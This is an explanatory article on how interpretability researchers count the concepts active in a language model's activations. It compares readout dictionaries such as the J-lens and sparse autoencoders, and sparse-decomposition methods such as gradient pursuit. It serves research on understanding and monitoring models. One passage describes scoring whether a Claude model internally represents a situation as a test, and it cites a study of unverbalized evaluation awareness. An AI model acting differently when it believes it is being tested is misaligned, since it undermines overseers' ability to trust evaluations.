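# Counting the concepts a language model uses at once with a fixed set of readout vectors

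## What a count of active concepts measures

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. To estimate how many concepts a model has active at a given moment, researchers compare an activation with a fixed set of vectors, each representing a word or some other feature, and count the matches. The best-known count of this kind appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in July 2026. Most of the paper's measurements are of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

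### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A model reading the list "shark, horse, eagle, frog" first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token occupies one position. At every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which it updates in a series of stages called layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. Layers can also use information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, so the vector at the comma after "eagle" may well contain information about sharks.

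A count starts from one such vector, the value of the residual stream at one position and one layer. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, it consists of 4,096 numbers. To find "shark" among them, researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

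h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where h is the activation, aᵢ is the direction for concept i, and zᵢ is the strength with which that concept is present, which is zero for most concepts most of the time. To measure the strength of "shark", one multiplies h number by number with a readout vector for "shark" and adds up the products.

A readout vector can point in a different direction from the one it is meant to detect. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost at right angles and the reading is still accurate. However, the readout vector for "shark" must be nearly at right angles to the directions of all the *other* concepts. Otherwise, an active "horse" raises or lowers the reading for "shark", which is called interference. The hypothesis is also only an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes quantities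 that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions. It is not obvious how many vectors each of these should count for.

### Stored directions and active directions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss most of the topics in an encyclopedia presumably needs more. The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. Under this hypothesis, the model uses directions that overlap slightly, and the overlap causes limited interference because only a few directions are active at any moment.

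Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which a single number stores two words, with +1 for "shark" and −1 for "horse". If one word is active, the sign shows which. If both are active, the sum is 0, the same as when neither is. When each word is active at one position in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active at only one position in ten thousand, so a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both words nearly all the time. The best purely linear readout explains at most half of the variance of either word, however rare the words are, so a weak linear reading is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

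In larger spaces, two numbers matter: how many directions the model stores, m, and how many are active at once, k. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs if linear readouts are to measure every concept to within a fixed error, whichever k concepts happen to be active. Their construction draws the directions at random, which in a large space makes any two of them nearly perpendicular. If every overlap is smaller than the permitted error divided by k, then k active concepts together cannot push a reading off by more than the permitted error. The number of dimensions this takes grows as k² log m, and the authors prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better. Going from one million stored concepts to two million adds about 5 percent to the requirement. Going from ten active concepts to twenty multiplies it by four. (A method that searches for the smallest set of directions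 that would explain the whole activation, instead of reading off each concept separately, can make do with dimensions in proportion to k log(m/k).)

This result concerns what some arrangement could achieve in the worst case, not what any trained model has done. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how much overlap a real model tolerates from the similarities between its stored token vectors, then calculates how many directions fit into the space at that tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, the estimate is about 40 million. This figure deserves some caution because Guha fitted the formula to arrangements of at most 32,000 vectors, less than a thousandth of that number. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to the tolerance. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, raising the permitted overlap from 0.05 to 0.09 increases it from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore treats the estimate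 as a limit on what the geometry allows, more useful for comparing models than as an absolute number.

Even a reliable estimate of how many directions the model has room for, such as 40 million, would not determine how many concepts are active at once. The model's capacity is the same for every text, but the number of active concepts can change from one token's activation to the next, for example between the comma after "eagle" and the token that follows it.

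### Four quantities that a count might mean

With storage set aside, the question "how many concepts are active?" still has at least four readings, and published numbers slide between them.

The procedure returns the number of *active vectors*, meaning the readout vectors that the rule counts as present in the activation. This may differ from the number of *distinct concepts*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the readouts included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" as well as "shark" itself. A reader might reasonably call these six vectors one concept, or perhaps two (a shark and the sea), and there is no agreed rule for grouping them. The Anthropic researchers warn that several vectors may together represent one broader concept, and that their estimate is a number of vectors. Their own overview nevertheless refers to tens of concepts, and the company's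 summary for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), refers to "only a few dozen concepts at a time", so people who read only the summary will take away a claim that the measurement does not support.

A third quantity is the number of *concepts that affect the computation*. "Shark" might be readable at the twentieth comma of the list and make no difference to what the model writes next. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated that this happens using passages in Spanish. While the model processed a question about each passage, they swapped the "Spanish" component of its activations for the "French" one. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages,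 the language's name was about equally readable under every task, but the swap changed the answers only when the model had to name the language or reason from it.

A model can also use information that the readouts do not show. When the model had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place although no number appeared in the readouts, so it must have kept track of the length in some form that the readout vectors did not pick up. Shi and colleagues separate readability from use in a scale of six levels of claim about a feature. Near the bottom is the claim that some method can read the feature from the activation. The claim that the model uses the feature ranks higher and needs support from an intervention, such as exchanging Spanish for French. Even a careful count made from readouts alone supports only the lower-level claims.

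The last quantity is *the most the model could hold*, a maximum over all possible inputs, which is what people usually mean by capacity. If the list has four animals and the count finds all four, the result reflects the length of the list at least as much as any limit in the model. Learning about the limit requires lengthening the list until earlier words start to drop out, and even then the answer holds for lists and may not apply to other inputs, such as a legal argument. Shi and colleagues found the word "capacity" used for seven different quantities, including the ratio of features to dimensions and the number of dimensions a given readout method needs.

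### The bounded probe

These counting methods can find only the concepts that their dictionary, threshold and maximum count allow. Changing any of the three can change the count, even if the model stays the same.

The dictionary is the whole fixed set of readout vectors. Anthropic's contains one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, which the researchers derive from the average effect of an activation on the tokens the model produces then or later. If "shark" is a single token, it has a vector, but an animal whose name takes several tokens does not, so the count will miss it or register a nearby concept instead. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers hope the space these vectors describe approximates the one in which the model thinks, but that the two are not the same.

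The threshold is the weakest signal that the rule counts as presence. Superposition makes a threshold necessary because, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one active feature will activate others to a lesser extent, and the real activity has to be separated from this noise. Another small case in Shi and colleagues' survey shows how much the count can depend on the threshold. The directions for "shark", "horse" and "eagle" lie in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, and the same three directions are used as readout vectors. Each active word, at strength 1, then contributes 1 to its own reading and −½ to each of the other two.

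| Words active | Readings for shark, horse, eagle | Count at threshold 0.4 | Count at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shark | 1, −½, −½ | 1 | 1 |
| shark, horse | ½, ½, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| shark, horse, eagle | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two words active, the count is two or zero, depending on the threshold the researcher picked. With three, the count is zero at any positive threshold because the three directions cancel. The activation is then the same as for an empty list, so no method could recover the words from it.

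Interference can also inflate a count. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates superposition with five directions that form a regular pentagon in a plane. If one direction is active at strength 1, the readings for its two neighbours are about 0.31 each, so a threshold of 0.3 gives a count of three when only one direction is active. There is also no natural value for the threshold. The paper on holism leaves open whether a model treats activity below some level as noise or separates the two in a more elaborate way, so the researcher's threshold may differ from whatever distinction the model's later layers make.

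The maximum count is the largest number of vectors the procedure may return. Anthropic's researchers usually allow no more than 25 in a decomposition, and in their list experiments a word counts as present if it ranks among the 25 highest readouts. If forty animals were active at one layer, such a rule would count at most 25 of them. A result at the maximum may therefore reflect only that limit. A result well below it has some other cause, which could still be the threshold or the dictionary.

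### One position and layer, or many

A count also depends on which layers and positions it covers, because the active concepts change from layer to layer even at a single position. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout for 21 reached the top rank first, the one for 42 somewhat later, and the one for 49 only in the final layers. Pooling the top-ranked numbers across layers gives a count of three, although counting at a single layer gives one. Pooling over positions also raises the count. Over a list of eighty animals, it could in principle give all eighty, even if the model never had more than a few of them active at once.

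Anthropic's list experiments pool layers by counting a word if it ranks high enough at any workspace layer. These are the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth, where readouts carry abstract content that lasts over several tokens. The estimate of active vectors applies to one layer at a time, so it is probably smaller than the pooled count.

The same paper reports about 25 active vectors at a typical position and layer, but when the text is a list of unrelated words, it finds only about six of those words at any one comma, and one or two at any single layer. All three figures come from the same kind of readout vector in the same model, so the difference must come from what each procedure counts and the text it is applied to.

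## Choosing the set of readout vectors

Anthropic's researchers would probably have obtained different counts with a different dictionary, so anyone planning such a measurement has to choose a dictionary first. Three of the five common options are lenses, which take their vectors from the model's vocabulary. The other two are the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from activations and lists of concepts that researchers draw up by hand.

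| Dictionary | Readout vector for "shark" | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The vector that scores "shark" as the next token after the last layer | One per vocabulary token |
| Tuned lens | The same vector, adjusted by a matrix that researchers train to predict the output | One per vocabulary token |
| J-lens | The same vector, adjusted by a matrix of average causal effects | One per vocabulary token |
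| Sparse autoencoder | A learned direction that responds to sharks, if there is one | Fixed before training |
| Hand-picked list | Often the activation for a prompt about sharks, minus the average for other topics | Length of the list |

### Logit lens and tuned lens

The logit lens takes the fixed matrix that gives the token scores after the last layer, known as the unembedding matrix W_U, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer. The matrix has one row for each token, and a normalization comes first, as it does at the model's output:

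logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the readout vector for "shark" is its row of W_U. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, explains that the result indicates which token the model would produce if all later layers contributed nothing. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model, where there is little left to add. It is less plausible in earlier layers, because the layers that follow also change how the model encodes information, and the direction for "shark" in the middle of the model may differ from the one the output step uses. According to earlier work summarized in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), activation statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, and the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

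The tuned lens corrects for this drift by training a matrix and a constant vector (the bias) for each layer to convert its activations into the last layer's format. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), for instance, the conversion initially leaves activations unchanged, so the lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Training then reduces the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's output and the model's. Training therefore favors any information in the activation that helps predict the next token, whether or not the later layers use it.

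### Building a J-lens vector

The J-lens also places a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but this matrix comes from cause and effect inside the model. Its construction begins with a single prompt. Suppose one makes a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′, since attention carries information forward. To a first approximation the effect is linear, and a table of slopes called the Jacobian describes it:

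∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, this is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th final number per unit change in the j-th number at layer ℓ.

The second step is to average these matrices over source positions, over all present and later target positions, and over prompts:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

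Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text resembling the model's pretraining data. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a present or later target position, so the average covers more than eight million Jacobians. The code avoids computing each one separately by summing the final residual streams over all positions and backpropagating from that sum, once for each of its components. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the method to the Mamba architecture, also uses the sum in its definition. For sequences of equal length, the sum is a constant multiple of the average, so using it lengthens all the resulting vectors by the same factor without changing their directions.

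Finally, one multiplies by the unembedding matrix. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token at each layer. A complete readout also includes the normalization:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens again.

Averaging separates a model's general tendency to say a word from its use of that word in one context. Suppose that a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of 1,000 prompts. In only ten of them, which ask how many legs the animal has, the same push also raises "eight" by 3. A Jacobian from one of these ten prompts alone would suggest that the direction mainly stands for "eight". In the average over all 1,000, "spider" keeps its 0.3 and "eight" falls to 0.03. The lens therefore associates the direction with "spider", the word that the push makes more likely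 across many contexts. For the same reason, a J-lens readout indicates what the model could go on to say. As *Silent Alarm* (2026) points out, it is not a prediction of the next token.

There is also a mathematical argument for the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a form of Stein's lemma to relate it to the best possible linear readout. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average slope of any smooth function of them would equal the slope of its best linear prediction. The paper then works out how the approximation worsens when, as in real models, activations are not Gaussian and the later layers are not linear. This suggests that a causal J-lens and a correlational trained lens differ partly in degree. Under ideal conditions, a linear map fitted to the model's present and future outputs would be much the same matrix.

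Most of the choices the recipe leaves open appear to matter little. Anthropic's default for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. Holding the attention pattern fixed, or using medians instead of means, gave broadly similar results. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, and more data gave modest gains.

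The length of the vectors matters more for counting. If the vector for "shark" is twice as long as the one for "horse", an activation aligned equally well with both gives "shark" twice the reading, so "shark" passes a shared threshold more easily. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses J-lens vectors to pass information between models, avoids this by building the final normalization's fixed weights into each vector and then scaling it to length one.

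### Recovering an unspoken intermediate

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-hop reasoning, association, multilingual text, order of operations, poetry and typos. In each prompt, the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. In one multi-hop prompt, for example, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the lens's k highest-ranked tokens at any layer. The researchers plotted the share of intermediates recovered against the logarithm of k and scored each lens by the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

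The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop reasoning and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry.

The layer-by-layer readouts show how the two older lenses fail. On the Mars prompt, the J-lens shows "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent onward because it is trained to match the model's output. Early activations already contain signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and the best way to match the output is to report the most likely token of that kind. "Mars" appears in some of the tuned lens's readouts, but ranks below the output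 predictions. On the association and poetry prompts, the next token at the position examined was only a period or a line break. A count with a tuned lens would therefore tend to include next-token candidates, including several for the same slot in the sentence.

A vector can also recover the right word without being the direction that the model computes with, so the researchers tested the vectors by intervention. On the multi-hop prompts, removing the intermediate's J-lens vector from the activation changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate for another produced the answer implied by the new concept more often with J-lens vectors than with the others. The older lenses' vectors did change the output in these tests, though less, so *Understanding AI from the Inside*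 (2026), a survey, seems to go too far when it describes usefulness for intervention as largely absent from those lenses.

The order is reversed when the lenses are ranked by agreement with the model's next-token predictions. The tuned lens agrees best and the J-lens worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. The researchers regard this as a strength of the J-lens, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the computation behind it.

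The comparison is good evidence that the J-lens misses fewer concepts than the alternatives. It is much weaker evidence about false positives, because a lens scores well if "Mars" ranks near the top, whatever the other 24 words in the top 25 are. The researchers also chose single-token intermediates and counted success at any layer, so the scores may overstate what the lens recovers at the single layer to which the figure of about 25 applies.

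### Decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders

All three lenses are limited to the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its dictionary from a large collection of activations. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder converts an activation h into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. The decoder holds one vector for each entry and uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

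h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder vector. Training typically penalizes reconstruction error and the number or size of the nonzero strengths. The decoder vectors then serve as the dictionary.

The main advantage is breadth, since a feature does not need a name to get a vector. The main drawback is that people or other models must work out afterwards what each feature means, usually from the texts on which it is most active. *J-Space* also notes the drawback of having to train each dictionary for a particular place in the model and a particular degree of sparsity. A heavier penalty on nonzero strengths yields fewer active features for the same activation, so the count depends on the training settings as well as the model.

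The two kinds of dictionary also differ in what they contain. Anthropic's researchers projected the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoder features through the J-lens and measured how sharply each one concentrated on a few tokens. They labelled one strongly concentrated feature "numeric constraints and ranges", and its top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and the Spanish "lím". Counting autoencoder features would give one here, while counting J-lens vectors might give four. Most features were not concentrated in this way, including one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and another for the loop variable in code that counts down. Excluding features that merely promote the next token, at most about 15 percent of the dictionary passed the researchers' concentration threshold at any layer. A count of all active features would therefore include much bookkeeping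 that few people would call concepts.

Some evidence suggests that the best of these features are closer to what the model uses than J-lens vectors are. In the workspace layers, MLPs, the components of each layer that process every position separately, amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. In the early workspace layers, they amplify the features most concentrated in the J-lens even more. The researchers take this as a sign that J-lens vectors, which have to correspond to single tokens, only partly capture the directions the model works with.

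### Lists of concepts fixed in advance

A researcher can list the concepts of interest and construct a vector for each. One common method is to prompt the model with "Tell me about sharks", record the activation just before it answers, and subtract the average activation over many other topics. This works for names of any length and for ideas with no convenient name. However, the count can't exceed the number of concepts on the list.

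*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 500 concepts, such as "bread", "justice" and "orchids", each with its own vector for Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The study adds these vectors to the model's activations and tests whether the model detects them. A count that used the same vectors as readouts could not exceed 500. A single direction accounts for 18.4 percent of the variation among the vectors, and it lines up almost exactly with the difference between concepts the model tends to detect and those it does not. Shifting an activation along this direction would raise the readings for many concepts at once.

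In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) listed 108 arithmetic concepts before running any experiment, 51 for addition and 57 for multiplication. The list includes the digits, carries and partial products of the usual written method, along with properties such as whether a number is even. They examined five layers in each of three open models, always at the equals sign just before the answer. They called a concept decodable if the average activation changed with the concept's value by more than expected from chance. Without preprocessing the activations, they found that the concept was decodable in 1,445 of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept, or 89 percent. Decodability is measured across a whole set of problems, so it does not show that a concept is active in any one activation. A researcher who counted every decodable concept as active would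 get a number close to the length of the list, and a longer list of the same kind would presumably raise it.

Such a list can also make a count too high. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry of 2. A probe for the last digit can succeed by decoding this product, so the entries for the product, the digit and the carry may all reflect one quantity in the model. Kumar and colleagues found that the directions for 78 to 91 percent of concept pairs, depending on the model and task, were closer together than chance would predict.

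A hand-made vector and a J-lens vector with the same name measure different things. Anthropic's researchers made concept vectors with the "Tell me about" recipe and approximated each one with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation typically captured only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. Yet when the model had to report a concept, swapping that part of the vector brought the new concept into the model's five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the vector and 88 percent for pure J-lens vectors. A reading taken with the full concept vector mostly reflects components that a J-lens count leaves out, so agreement or disagreement between the two counts is hard to interpret.

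### Which layers to include

A lens has a separate set of vectors for each layer, so choosing a dictionary also means choosing layers. Anthropic's researchers used four statistics to identify the workspace layers of Sonnet 4.5.

The first statistic is how often the top J-lens tokens include the model's actual next-token prediction. This is close to zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly in the middle and jumps in the last few. The second is excess kurtosis, which is high when a readout is sharply peaked on a few tokens and near zero when the scores are spread out as random numbers would be. It starts to rise about a third of the way through the model and falls near the end. The third is how much the top token persists across nearby positions, compared with a shuffled order. This is highest in the middle layers and falls back towards chance as the readouts shift to predicting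 the next token. The fourth depends only on the vectors, and is the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation among them. A few dimensions are enough in the early layers, but at around 38 percent of the model's depth the vectors spread out to cover most of the space.

All four statistics depend on the J-lens. If the lens detects nothing in the first third of the model, the model may have no content there that it could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read that content. Some evidence favours the second explanation. The early J-lens vectors are concentrated in a few dimensions, so they are poor at distinguishing "shark" from "horse". Yet an activation at the first layer encodes which token it belongs to, so information about sharks must be present there in some form.

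Distance from the output may be part of the problem. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In both looped models tested, a lens targeting the final state failed as a readout, even though it was fitted with the standard procedure. Changing only the target, to a state that each activation could reach, produced a family of usable lenses, and interventions along their vectors changed the models' answers in the predicted way. At least in these models, the first lens's failure did not mean that the content was missing.

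To look for a boundary without using the lens, Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 ambiguous words, made by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. They placed each blend in an ordinary sentence and measured where its activation lay on the line between the activations for the two pure names. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly along this line as the proportions changed. From about 38 percent of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

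So something in the model does change at the depth where the lens becomes informative. But the smooth movement in the early layers means that they already held information about both countries. The J-lens also ranked unmixed country names highly just a few layers into the model, well before the 38 percent mark. The range is therefore a sensible place to count, but a low count in earlier layers does not show that they contain no concepts.

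At the upper end, the count could wrongly include candidates for the next word. The researchers acknowledge that they set this boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of where the workspace ends.

Other studies have since adopted the range for different models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the 38 to 92 percent range to the 63 layers of its lens, while *U-Space* (2026) always reads a single layer at two-thirds depth. Fixing the layers beforehand prevents researchers from picking whichever layer gives the result they like best. However, the transition is more gradual in some models than in Sonnet 4.5, so recomputing the four statistics for each new model would be safer than reusing the percentages.

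Sources use the term "J-space" differently. In Anthropic's paper, it means the set of activations, at any layer, that are sums of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for the range of layers where the lens works best.

### Results on open models

Anthropic's comparisons use its own models, which outsiders cannot inspect, but the company released code and prompts, and others have since fitted the lens to models with public weights. *J-Space* gave Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the beginning of a sentence about the animal that spins webs. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replaced it at the top.

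An online guide, *The Jacobian lens*, reports scores on the paper's six sets of prompts. Its J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six, with 0.781 against 0.432 on the typo set. Like the paper's scores, these use the best rank over many layers.

The results for GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, are less encouraging. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on LessWrong, the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The measure may explain part of the gap, since any score that rewards agreement with the final output also favours the logit lens in Anthropic's own tests. The post also identifies a possible source of false positives, a fixed bias that the last step of the readout adds to every token's score under both lenses. This bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, so it tends to raise the scores of common words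 whatever the activation contains. Subtracting the bias changed the ranks drastically, from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens at the first layer, but the logit lens stayed ahead.

It is not yet clear how large a model must be for the lens to work well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B. Its developers found that swaps in the smaller models easily overshot and needed fewer layers to work as intended.

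A ready-made lens also has to match the exact version of the model, because the matrix J_ℓ describes one set of weights and further training changes them. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but Neuronpedia's lens came from the base model, the version before instruction tuning. The study therefore fitted a new lens on 100 Wikipedia passages and kept the ready-made one as a secondary readout.

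## Counting the active vectors in an activation

Multiplying an activation by every readout vector in a dictionary gives tens of thousands of scores, few of them exactly zero, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which vectors count as active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses different rules in different experiments. Its estimate of about 25 active vectors comes from sparse decomposition, which approximates the activation by a weighted sum of a few vectors. Its results on lists of unrelated words come from ranking the scores, and this difference alone makes them hard to compare with the estimate.

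### Ranking, thresholds and sparse decomposition

A dictionary of three vectors is enough to show how the rules differ. Let a be the vector for "shark" and b the vector for "horse", both of length one and at right angles to each other. Let c, the vector for "animal", lie exactly halfway between them, so that c = (a + b)/√2. (The real vectors for these words need not be arranged so neatly.)

Suppose one activation, 3a, contains only "shark" at strength 3, and another, 3a + 2b, contains "shark" at strength 3 and "horse" at strength 2. The scores for shark, horse and animal are 3, 0 and 2.12 in the first activation, and 3, 2 and 3.54 in the second.

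| Rule | Active vectors in 3a | Active vectors in 3a + 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest scores | shark, animal | animal, shark |
| Every score of at least 1 | shark, animal | animal, shark, horse |
| Every score of at least 2.5 | shark | animal, shark |
| Sparse decomposition | shark | animal, shark |

Taking the k highest scores always returns k vectors, so this rule alone can't show how many are active. But a researcher who already knows which words to look for can count how many of them rank in the top k. Anthropic's researchers did this in their list experiments, with k = 25. They also varied the cutoff and checked how often words that never appeared in the prompt ranked as high. The main pattern did not depend on the cutoff, although a higher k increases the number of words counted.

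With a threshold, the count can vary from zero to the size of the dictionary, but the same threshold may not suit every vector. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test, Anthropic's researchers took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens readout and subtracted the average for one hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". This score centered near 1 in ordinary use of the model, and the highest-scoring evaluations were two to three units above that. A threshold of zero would have flagged most ordinary conversations. Counting with thresholds therefore requires a baseline for each vector in the dictionary, measured on text where the concept is absent.

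The count also depends on whether the threshold applies to the raw scores or to the probabilities after the softmax. Probabilities add up to one, so at most ten tokens can have a probability of 10 percent or more. Counting 25 vectors therefore requires a threshold of 4 percent or lower. A threshold on raw scores doesn't limit the count in this way.

Sparse decomposition finds a small group of vectors whose weighted sum is as close as possible to the activation. In 3a, "animal" has a score of 2.12 only because its vector overlaps with the "shark" vector. Subtracting three times the "shark" vector leaves nothing, so the decomposition does not include "animal". Anthropic's researchers use this method when they need a list of active concepts, and they report that it typically gives a less redundant set than picking the vectors with the highest scores.

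### Why one activation has many decompositions

The bottom right cell of the table contains a mistake. The activation was built from "shark" and "horse", but the decomposition returns "shark" and "animal". This is possible because 3a + 2b and 1a + 2.83c are the same vector. More generally, for any number t,

3a + 2b = (3 − t/√2)a + (2 − t/√2)b + tc

and all three weights are zero or positive as long as t lies between 0 and 2√2, or about 2.83. At t = 0, the activation consists of "shark" and "horse". At t = 2√2, it consists of "shark" and "animal". In between, it contains all three.

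The ambiguity arises because the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more vectors than the space has dimensions. Blumensath and Davies (2008) note in *Gradient Pursuits* that infinitely many sets of weights then satisfy the equation. A J-lens for Llama 2 7B would have 32,000 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 27,904 independent ways to change the weights without changing the weighted sum of the vectors. Ruling out negative weights removes some of these sets but can still leave infinitely many, as the example shows.

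One remedy is to choose the decomposition with the fewest vectors. In the example, this gives a count of two, since no single vector in the dictionary equals 3a + 2b and two are enough. But it does not determine which concepts to name, because two different pairs produce the same activation. Finding the smallest set is also NP-hard in general, so researchers have to use approximate methods for large dictionaries.

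One family of approximations, which includes the LASSO, minimizes the sum of the vectors' weights instead of the number of vectors, because the sum is much easier to minimize. The sum is 5 for "shark" and "horse" and about 3.83 for "shark" and "animal", so this method also selects the wrong pair. The activation does not contain the information needed to choose between the pairs. A researcher would need other evidence, such as the text the model has read or how removing "horse" changes the output.

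### Gradient pursuit

Anthropic's researchers compute their decompositions by gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies developed for signal processing, where the same problem comes up in tasks such as removing noise from audio. It is a greedy method: it adds vectors one at a time, always taking the one that looks best at that moment, and never goes back to consider a different combination. Two older greedy methods, matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit, follow almost the same procedure. All three begin with a remainder equal to the whole activation and then repeat four steps:

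1. Multiply the remainder by every vector in the dictionary.
2. Select the vector with the largest product.
3. Adjust the weights.
4. Subtract the new weighted sum from the activation to get the next remainder.

The methods differ in how they adjust the weights. Matching pursuit changes only the weight of the vector it has just selected. This takes little computation, but the earlier weights may no longer be the best ones after an overlapping vector is added.

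Orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes the weights of all selected vectors to find the combination closest to the activation. The remainder is then at right angles to every selected vector, so the method never selects the same vector twice. The usual implementations need additional memory, which can be a problem when the dictionary is large.

Gradient pursuit also adjusts all the selected weights, but takes only one step towards the best combination. It moves in the direction in which the squared error falls fastest. This direction consists of the products from the first step, restricted to the selected vectors, so it costs nothing extra to compute. The only new quantity is the length of the step:

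step = ⟨r, Φd⟩ / ‖Φd‖²

Here r is the remainder, d is the list of changes to the weights, and Φd is the resulting change in the weighted sum. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The formula gives the step size that reduces the error most along d, though a different direction might have reduced it further.

The published method selects the vector with the largest product, regardless of sign, and allows negative weights. A J-lens decomposition allows only nonnegative weights, so an implementation must consider only positive products when adding a vector and keep the weights nonnegative. As with thresholds, it is simplest to scale all vectors to length one first.

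### The 3a + 2b example, step by step

In the first round, the products are 3 for "shark", 2 for "horse" and 3.54 for "animal". "Animal" has the largest product, so it comes first, with a weight of 3.54, although it was not one of the concepts used to make the activation. The remainder is 0.5a − 0.5b.

In the second round, the products are 0.5 for "shark", −0.5 for "horse" and 0 for "animal". The first choice removed so much of the b direction that "horse" now has a negative product, so the method selects "shark". Orthogonal matching pursuit then recomputes both weights and gets 2.83c + 1a, which equals the activation exactly.

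Gradient pursuit takes longer. The product for "animal" is 0, so the first step after selecting "shark" changes only the weight of "shark", and the result is 3.54c + 0.5a. The remainder is now −0.5b, so the sum contains too much of b. No unselected vector has a positive product, but further updates to the two selected weights gradually correct the excess.

| Update | Weight of "animal" | Weight of "shark" | Length of remainder |
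|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.01 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
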